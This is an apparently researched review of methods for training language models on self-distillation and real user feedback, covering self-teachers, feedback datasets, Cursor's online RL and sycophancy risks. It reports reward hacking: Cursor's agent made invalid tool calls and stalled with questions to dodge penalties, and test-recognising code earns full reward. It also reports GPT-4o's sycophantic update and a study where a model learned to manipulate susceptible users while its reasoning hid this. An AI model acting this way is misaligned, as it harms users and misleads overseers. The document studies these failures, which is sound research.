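In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD that they tried on Qwen models had negative similarities, from −0.21 to −0.07.

The measure gives GRPO an advantage because the reference direction also comes from GRPO, and noise in that reference pulls every similarity towards zero. It also describes only the first small step. With Qwen3-8B, OPSD had a similarity of about −0.16 when the self-teacher used thinking mode, yet 200 updates raised the student's accuracy with thinking off by 14 to 25 points. So a negative value doesn't rule out improvement in another way, such as learning to reason at length.

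There is a theoretical reason to expect the directions to match. Suppose an ideal self-teacher, π*, makes each answer more likely in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is a constant. Then

log( π*(y | x) / π(y | x) ) = R(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The left side is the advantage that self-distillation gives the whole answer y, and the right side is the rescaled reward minus a baseline that depends only on the question. Self-distillation with this self-teacher would follow the same direction as the policy gradient. The measured similarities suggest that real self-teachers are far from this ideal, at least on these problems.

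Self-distillation's gradients had low noise, as its supporters promise. On a scale where 0 means that repeated estimates of a gradient agree perfectly, they scored at most 0.05, while GRPO's scored between 1.97 and 4.11. This fits the trade-off between bias and noise that Hübotter and colleagues described. More attempts reduce the noise in GRPO's advantages, but they don't remove bias, or consistent error, from a self-teacher's advantages.

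Outcome rewards are sparse, but their main strength is that they have no such bias, apart from small distortions from clipping and rescaling. But they are unbiased only for what the tests measure, so an agent that writes code to recognise the test cases also gets a reward of 1.

### Can the self-teacher find the mistake?

A model acting as its own teacher can use a solution without being able to grade an answer. Qiu and Agarwal selected 35 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve in 12 attempts each. The model got 59 per cent of new attempts right with the solution in its prompt and none right without it. When it had to continue from a partial answer containing an error, it recovered 88.5 per cent of the time with the solution and 63.0 per cent without it.

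But when Qiu and Agarwal asked self-teachers of three sizes whether a partial answer was correct so far, they caught only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of the wrong ones, even when given the solution. Some of these failures were replies that the grading program couldn't read. Such replies made up between 3 and 21 per cent of the total. In most settings, the token ratings separated wrong answers from right ones about as well as chance.

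Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the ratings change at the point where an answer goes wrong. Other models marked the first error in each of several thousand failed attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems. The researchers compared the self-teacher's ratings just after the error with its ratings of error-free passages in the same attempt. The table gives the range of results across three models and three sets of problems, measured in standard deviations of the ratings for error-free passages.

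| What the self-teacher sees | Extra change in its predictions at the error | Effect on the rating of the student's words there |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | −0.17 to +0.21 | −0.41 to +0.17 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.63 to +1.20 | −0.90 to −0.29 |
| A critique by the student model | +0.13 to +0.54 | −0.42 to −0.01 |

The self-teacher barely reacted to the error when given only the solution, but when given a critique, it made the wrong words at the error less likely. GPT-5.2 had access to the same solution when it wrote the critique, so the critique mainly put the same information in a more usable form. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution step by step. A model can do this while writing a critique, but nothing prompts it to do so when it only rates existing tokens.

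Critiques also had the opposite effect on hesitation from the one Robert and Qader describe. In the logic puzzles, the self-teacher with a critique preferred a word such as "wait" or "but" as the next token 23.9 per cent of the time after errors and 7.7 per cent of the time after correct passages. With the solution, it preferred such a word 4.9 per cent of the time after both errors and correct passages.

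Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and explained what was wrong with it. The researchers removed one part at a time and found that the quotation mostly helped the self-teacher react in the right place, while the explanation did most to lower the rating of the wrong words. With a larger self-teacher, the quotation alone could raise that rating.

An error trace that points to line 41 and names the missing function gives both the location of the error and the reason for it. "You should have checked the file first" gives a reason, but the self-teacher still has to find the edit that was made without checking. "That's wrong" gives neither, so there is little reason to expect useful ratings from it.

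### Which kinds of information help?

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for corrections. A separate 32-billion-parameter model compared each answer by a small student with the reference solution, copied the correct steps word for word, and rewrote the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The self-teacher saw this corrected version. On new mathematics problems, the student averaged 35.8 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent when its self-teacher saw the reference solution instead and 19.7 per cent with GRPO.

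Kara and Ersoy explain the difference by looking at individual tokens. A reference solution usually differs from the model's answer in approach and wording, so the self-teacher gave low ratings to nearly every token, even in fully correct answers. With the corrected version, the low ratings clustered around the mistakes. The critic had to copy the correct steps, because when it wrote only that a step was correct, the ratings of that step fell again.

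The experiment was small, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 282 training problems and 30 test problems. The published figures are each method's best score on the test problems at any point in training, and a lead of 5.27 points amounts to fewer than two problems. The self-teacher also used thinking mode while the student didn't, so some of the 16-point lead over GRPO may come from learning to reason at length. This can't explain the lead over the reference solution, because both self-teachers in that comparison used thinking mode.

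Robert and Qader propose that information will help only if the student can work it out for itself once it is no longer provided. The table is a shortened version of theirs.

| What the self-teacher sees | Can the student work it out later? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | No | Harmful or none |
| A worked solution | No | Harmful for models that reason at length |
| The first half of a solution | Partly | Positive |
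| A plan or hints | Yes | Positive |
| A critique of the student's own steps | Yes | Positive |
| Criteria for a good answer | Yes | More varied answers, little gain in accuracy |
| Output from running a program | Yes | Positive |

The evidence behind the table is uneven. The result for plans and hints comes from a strong model teaching a weaker one, not from self-distillation. The result for program output is SDPO's original lead in programming. Two months after the review appeared, Adhinarta and colleagues showed that this lead didn't extend to new problems.

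For agents, the rule must be read more broadly, because an agent can look things up. The student can't deduce the name `read_date`, but it can find it by opening the file. Under this rule, then, a correction that teaches the agent to look is better than one that supplies what it would have found.

### Proposed repairs

Worked solutions can help if researchers filter the ratings. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, which also records the predictions of a self-teacher that sees the solution but not the problem. Tokens this self-teacher favours probably reflect the solution's wording, so the method discounts them. After 100 updates, Purified OPSD had raised students' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while standard OPSD had lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The self-teacher and student both used thinking mode, so thinking mode can't explain the gain.

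DemoPSD reduces the self-teacher's influence wherever it disagrees strongly with the student. It trains towards a mixture of the two predictions, where q is the self-teacher's and p the student's:

target ∝ q^(1−α) · p^α

This multiplies each token's advantage by 1 − α, where α is zero when the predictions match and rises with their disagreement to a maximum of 0.15.

Li, Shi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four sciences. It averaged 65.1 per cent with DemoPSD, 63.4 with SDPO and 60.5 with GRPO. On harder questions from another source, it averaged 54.4 per cent with DemoPSD and 46.5 with SDPO, mainly because SDPO's results got worse as training went on. But the researchers report the best of several settings for each science, which may account for some of DemoPSD's 1.7-point lead over SDPO in the first comparison.

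DemoPSD made a surprisingly large difference on the harder questions, given that α averaged only 0.03 to 0.06 and most advantages hardly changed. Strong disagreement is an imperfect sign of leakage. In SDPO's `range` example, the self-teacher disagreed strongly about the plus sign because it was the mistake. With a much higher maximum, DemoPSD would suppress good corrections along with the leaks.

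*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) changes the self-teacher's input. It makes several copies of a solution, hides different passages in each, and averages the self-teacher's predictions over the copies. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 when a certain line of the solution is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. If half of the copies hide that line, the average is 0.5. A token that is likely whether or not the line is visible keeps its high probability. MASS also gives less weight to positions where the copies disagree, because the average is less reliable there.

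In three mathematics competitions, MASS raised Qwen3-8B's average from 66.0 to 73.2 per cent, while OPSD reached 69.0. MASS also beat OPSD with the three other models tested. In a longer run with Qwen3-4B, OPSD peaked early and then declined, while MASS kept improving. Adhinarta and colleagues found that a self-teacher without a solution could do as well as one with a solution. Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a self-teacher without a solution, so it shows that MASS is better than standard OPSD but not how much the solution contributes.

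*EviSD* (2026), a method for agents that search for information, limits the self-teacher's role much as *Self-Distilled RLVR* does. The outcome reward decides whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher only adjusts by how much. This reduces the damage a biased rating can do, but corrections no longer help when every attempt in a group fails, which is when they would be most useful.

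### Corrections from users and tools

Some of these criticisms apply only to worked solutions in mathematics. The thinking-mode effect arises when the self-teacher reasons at length and the student doesn't. If both use the same mode and weights, their predictions differ only because of the correction. Kara and Ersoy's finding about wording also matters less for a short remark than for a full solution, because a remark contains no alternative text for the self-teacher's predictions to favor. The finding does apply when SDPO gives the self-teacher another successful attempt.

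The poor results on new programming problems are more relevant to agents, because SDPO's self-teacher receives error messages and failed tests for these problems. It also receives any successful attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of information led to the memorisation. An error message that names something specific to one project could contribute to memorisation.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) isolates the effect of feedback better. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote programs for graphics processors, and its score was the share of programs that were correct and faster than a reference version. With self-distillation, the model scored 26.3 per cent when the self-teacher saw the results of running the programs and 30.4 per cent when it didn't. The standard deviations over three runs were 8.6 and 7.6 points, so the averages alone show no clear difference. But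 the score was lower with feedback in all three pairs of runs, by 3 to 5 points.

Barnes suggests that feedback added nothing because the measured speed already provides a detailed reward. A simpler possibility is that the training barely changed the model. In the first run, the model scored 37.5 per cent before any training, 35.6 after self-distillation with feedback and 38.8 without it. The test covered only five tasks, so it is weak evidence against learning from tool output in general.

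Two studies of agents found that self-teaching from feedback has limits, but did not find that it does harm. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest improvements when the self-teacher sees the environment's response to each action, and proposes also training the model to predict that response. *PR-OPD* (2026) points out that feedback may help a self-teacher recognise a constraint it had overlooked, but that the token ratings pass little of that understanding on to the student.

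None of these experiments used corrections from real users. Adhinarta and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with checkable answers and say that self-distillation may still be useful elsewhere. Many user corrections concern tone, length or format, which a model can often fix without discovering anything new, so they fit Robert and Qader's rule better than a worked solution does. But conversations lack the test results that *EviSD* relies on to limit the harm when the self-teacher misinterprets feedback.

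## Does it work with real users?

The simulated users in the OpenClaw-RL tests each had one fixed preference and kept complaining until the assistant met it. Real people want several things at once, change their minds and often leave without comment. Most public research on real users uses two collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people tried out and compared language models. WildChat comes from people who used ChatGPT for free in exchange for sharing their conversations with researchers.

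### How often do users give feedback?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, started with 300 LMSYS conversations in which the user had written more than once, and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of these conversations, or about a third. Only 9 pieces were positive. Of the rest, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 24 asked for something missing from the answer, 13 said only that the answer was wrong, and 18 pointed out an error and how to fix it. Those 18 explicit corrections appeared in at most 8 per cent of the conversations.

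Three other groups counted feedback in WildChat. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o look for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort users' messages into types.

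| Count | Collection | Unit | Share with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS | Conversations with several user messages | 35 |
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat | Conversations with several user messages | 13 |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat | User messages after the first | 38 |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat | Each user's second message | 88 |

The three WildChat figures range from 13 to 88 per cent, partly because the units differ but mostly because the researchers defined feedback differently. If a user asks for labels on a plot's axes, Liu and colleagues count this as negative feedback because the first plot didn't satisfy the user, but someone else could call it a new request. OpenClaw-RL's judge would score it as a failure, so a large share of that system's scores depends on a definition that researchers disagree about.

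Even with a shared definition, feedback is hard to recognise. Two people labelling the same LMSYS conversations reached a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models did worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one that flagged 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of them were, and it missed another 43 real cases. They then ran it on the whole collection and gathered 173,859 examples. If it was equally accurate there, only about 75,000 of them were real. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations with every message labelled, and it found 36 per cent of the feedback. These are old models, and current ones may do better.

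Feedback from a real user also shouldn't always change how a model responds to everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has given useful information about one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9 per cent of the feedback this way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its decisions.

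Users also want conflicting things. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise the histories of 5,000 WildChat users. According to the summaries, 36 per cent preferred concise answers and 50 per cent preferred expansive ones. Training a shared model on one user's complaint that an answer is too long may make it worse for another user, even if the complaint was accurate for the person who made it.

### Does the feedback lead to better answers?

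Before training on feedback, researchers can test whether it helps a model rewrite a single answer. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a request, the original answer and the user's complaint, and asked for a better answer. They compared this with an answer GPT-4o-mini wrote from the request alone. A reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 19 per cent of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48 per cent, which is still no better than the answer written from the request alone.

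This comparison is flawed because the version written with the complaint also started from the old answer, often by a much weaker model, and may have kept some of its faults. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, they showed the model the old answer in both conditions, so only the feedback differed. They used 1,000 pieces of real feedback and had a judge check whether each new answer dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 89 per cent of cases with the feedback and 70 per cent without it. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without.

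But when a judge that hadn't seen the feedback compared the two versions directly, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. In cases where only the version written with feedback had dealt with the complaint, the judge chose that version in 34 per cent of Gemini's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen's, with ties counted as mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the feedback works but the judges can't detect the improvement, because a judge tends to miss the same problems that a model fails to fix on its own.

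The conclusion is better supported for planted errors than for real complaints. In a second set of tests, the researchers had a model insert a definite mistake into a good answer, such as a database command that deletes all users instead of only the inactive ones. Even then, the judge chose the corrected version over Gemini's uncorrected one only 55 per cent of the time. For real complaints, an answer counted as "fixed" if another judge, which had read the complaint, rated the new answer as addressing it. Human labels agreed closely with that judge on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but only weakly on real feedback (kappa 0.24). Some of the rewritten answers may therefore have addressed the complaint without better answering the original request.

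Still, automated evaluations of this kind of training need checking against human judgements. In the 2024 study, a human evaluator preferred the answers of a small model trained on positive feedback in 69 per cent of comparisons, while one reward model scored them higher in 31 per cent.

The planted errors also allow a comparison of evaluative and directive feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 49 per cent of the errors without help, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what the problem was, and 81 per cent when told how to fix it. The model received this feedback in its prompt, so these figures show how much information each kind contains, but not how much of it a model retains through training.

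### Training with and without the user's words

A model can improve after training on user conversations without learning from what the users wrote, because the training answers often come from a stronger model, which would help by itself. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by training small models on 20,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini, chosen or written in different ways. The table shows their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench uses longer, more detailed requests from real users.

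| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and clearly the worst on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed requests leave little to guess. A model trained on rewritten answers learns to supply things that users haven't yet asked for, which helps with a vague question but can lead it away from precise instructions. The invoicing agent would have the same problem if it learned from one user's "actually, put the year first" and then put the year first for someone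 who had asked for the day first.

They also tried rewarding answers that drew praise and penalising those that drew complaints, without using the content of the praise or complaints. Training Vicuna this way on LMSYS data left its MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

Shi and colleagues report more favourable results for WildFeedback, a set of 20,281 preference pairs built from WildChat. GPT-4o summarises what a dissatisfied user wanted, and a model writes a preferred answer with that summary in its prompt. Shi and colleagues compared WildFeedback with UltraFeedback, whose requests come from existing instruction datasets and whose preferences come from GPT-4o instead of users. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. The figures below are win rates adjusted for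 length.

| Model | Before training (%) | GPT-4o's answers, UltraFeedback (%) | GPT-4o's answers, WildFeedback (%) | Own answers, UltraFeedback (%) | Own answers, WildFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement also appears without any user feedback. WildFeedback added 1 to 4 points in five of the six comparisons and lost about 1 point in the other. The two datasets also contain different requests, so some of that advantage may come from practising on real requests rather than from the feedback on the answers.

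### Reinforcement learning from user conversations

Jin and colleagues kept the requests more nearly constant. In the first of their two methods, user-guided rewrites, a model revises its answer using the user's follow-up, then trains to prefer the revision to the original. The second, user-based rewards, also works for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using a summary of that user's earlier conversations, and the model trains to prefer the best answer to the worst.

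Each method had a matching baseline. One baseline rewrote answers without seeing the old answer or the feedback, and the other used the same reward model without the user summaries. Jin and colleagues tested them on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's history and judged whether that user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one. The last column gives results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions.

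| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred for the user (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward without user summary | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward with user summary | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Information about the user added 3 to 6 points when the judge knew the user and about 1 point or less on the general tests, as we'd expect if much of the feedback is personal. Ten people also preferred the two methods' answers to the untrained model's 73 and 74 per cent of the time, but that comparison doesn't show what the feedback added.

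The feedback needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Rewriting raised the result on the WildChat users by about 23 points with this filter, but only 2.5 points without it. A system that learns directly from every complaint would be closer to the unfiltered case.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced the answers with new ones written by Llama. A user's complaint could therefore refer to a fault in ChatGPT's answer that Llama's doesn't have. In a separate test on mathematics and science, average accuracy rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the users were simulated and only pointed to the step containing an error.

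### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method re-rates each word of an answer after showing the model the user's next message. It uses no reward model and no answers from a stronger model. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, they kept the 14,000 that had a follow-up, which contain about 50,000 exchanges. They also drew an unfiltered sample of the same size from WildChat. In the table, IFEval checks whether answers follow exact instructions, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and the Arena-Hard column covers mathematics and programming.

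| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Self-distillation, filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Self-distillation, unfiltered conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Self-distillation, filtered conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
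| Imitation of the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

With filtered data, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval is equivalent to about 21 of the 805 questions. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained 0.9 and 1.4 points. Only Qwen3-4B improved by much, but it got slightly worse at the hard technical questions, as Qwen3-8B did with unfiltered data. Filtering mattered much less for this method than for Jin and colleagues' rewrites, perhaps because an irrelevant message barely changes the model's ratings, whereas a rewrite always produces a new answer to train on.

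A model trained only to copy the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, got much worse, so imitation doesn't explain the gains. The gains must come from how the training used the follow-ups, although a test with follow-ups from unrelated conversations would show more clearly how much their content matters.

Because other models wrote the answers, this training wasn't on-policy. The policy gradient is derived for tokens that the current model wrote. When another model wrote them, the usual correction weights each token by how much more or less likely the current model was to write it than the original model. That requires the original model's probabilities, which the logs don't contain. Kleine Buening and colleagues left the correction out and accepted a biased update. A user may also have complained about a habit of GPT-3.5 that Qwen3 doesn't have, and lowering the probability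 of words that Qwen3 would rarely write teaches it little. The experiment may therefore underestimate what a model could learn from its own conversations.

The researchers used simulated users to study how a model learns from its own conversations. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual summaries, and also judged the results. It preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference. In another test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user and judge, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. These simulated users always had an opinion and expressed it consistently, which appears to be unusual among real users, judging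 by the WildChat logs.

### What happens in deployed systems?

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published the most detailed accounts of training a product on its use. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

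0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when p is above 25 per cent. The key press determines the score, so no judge has to interpret text. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect data for the next update. Releasing each version quickly keeps the training on-policy, which Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't do with old logs.

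The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers who are distracted by bad suggestions, but it is simpler than learning to write better code.

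In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Each cycle collects billions of tokens from use of the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. The researchers report that the reward is noisy even with on-policy data and that they need large batches to make progress.

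Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of the agent at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 per cent less often, and the agent responded 10.3 per cent faster. They give no margins of error, but the test measured real users' behaviour, so it avoids the dispute over whether a judge can recognise an improvement.

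Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had made an invalid tool call. The agent learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because those attempts carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. OpenClaw-RL has a similar gap because it doesn't score the last turn of a conversation.

The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward penalised bad code but not code it hadn't written. Under Tab's simplified reward, an edit with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance would be worth −0.05 on average, and a question would be worth 0. Tab was meant to stay silent in such cases, but an agent that keeps asking questions doesn't finish the job. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of responses containing edits was falling sharply. Both problems came from the way Cursor turned usage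 into a score, and would have occurred even if every user had judged the code perfectly.

Jackson and colleagues train on real use because a user's computer is easier to simulate than the user. Federico Cassano gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, which is that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than in production. But Cursor still used a simulated version of its software for reinforcement learning when it trained the later Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

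### Can a model learn one person's job?

Cursor's systems learn what suits its users in general. In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models need to learn the particulars of one workplace, such as how its systems fit together and which mistakes are common there. He argues that RLVR works where a model can make thousands of attempts from the same starting point, as in coding. But nobody can rerun an election campaign or a court case a thousand times, so a model has to learn such work from a small amount of real experience.

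Patel also doubts that a model can simply keep all its experience in its context. For Llama 3 70B, each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times the roughly 0.075 bits that training stores in the weights for each token of training text. Moving experience into the weights saves this space, but a model then needs far more examples than a person would to learn the same thing. Patel cites Tab, which learns a single objective from hundreds of millions of requests, and knows of no product that learns different things for different users in this way.

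Self-distillation is one of Patel's proposed solutions. By the end of 2027, a model might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and then train its weights to act as it did when the whole week was in its context. The results with simulated users above suggest that 50 exchanges can be enough to learn a style preference. Learning how an organisation works is harder, and is more like the programming problems, on which self-distillation taught little that carried over.

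An earlier essay by Patel drew the objection, on the blog Interconnects, that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and that the model needs better memory and better access to the user's information, not new weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel answers that relying on written notes is like teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and leave instructions for the next. The analogy works better for skills than for facts or preferences, which people do pass on in writing. In OpenClaw-RL's tests with a separate assistant for each simulated user, the memory system Mem0 did as well on average as changing the weights. A stronger test would give some real employees an assistant that keeps notes and others an assistant that updates its weights, then count how often each group has to repeat a correction.

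## What happens when users reward the wrong thing?

Training can make an agent worse even if a judge scores every reply correctly and a self-teacher interprets every correction as the user meant it. A user may be pleased with a wrong answer, or may want the agent to misbehave. The agent also decides much of what users see before they react. More accurate judges don't solve these problems, because the scores already match what users said.

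### Approval without accuracy

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

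A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the votes have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more in total when

0.6 · w > 0.3 · (1 − w)

This is true once w exceeds one third. A developer who gradually gives the votes more weight may see no problem with this question until the preferred answer flips.

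OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the change. Its automated tests looked good but didn't measure sycophancy, and users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor way to detect a fault caused by training on approval. OpenAI hasn't published how much the votes contributed compared with the other changes.

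More recent experiments show that approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. The model was 81.9 per cent accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 per cent without special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then used one version each, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the emails they wrote with it were about as good as those written with the others.

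But people didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the model without special instructions. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage the most accurate behaviour but wouldn't necessarily increase flattery. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a clear preference for unconditional validation.

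Researchers disagree about how strongly people prefer answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement overall, and much of it was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

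On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8 per cent of the time. That gap of 8.6 points grew to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, annotators responding to such claims preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Users whose reactions train an agent are probably more like the Arena voters, since they are also judging answers to their own questions.

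Users can also vote before the harm becomes apparent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for this or related harms got more thumbs-up votes than average. Some users sent relatives or partners messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and most expressed no regret.

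### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers rated especially well and away from those rated especially badly.

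In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2 per cent of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and kept giving the others sound advice.

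A policy can learn to give a small minority of users what they reward, even when most users reward the opposite, because it can give different people different answers. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and tailoring the answer earns 1. A developer might not notice a difference of 0.04 in the average, but in a conversation with a susceptible user the difference is 2. The model only needs a cue that distinguishes the two groups. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but targeting also emerged without such explicit cues.

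Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users from the original. Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either, because the reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but the researchers designed all the simulated users to be exploitable, so it doesn't measure how many real users would give that feedback.

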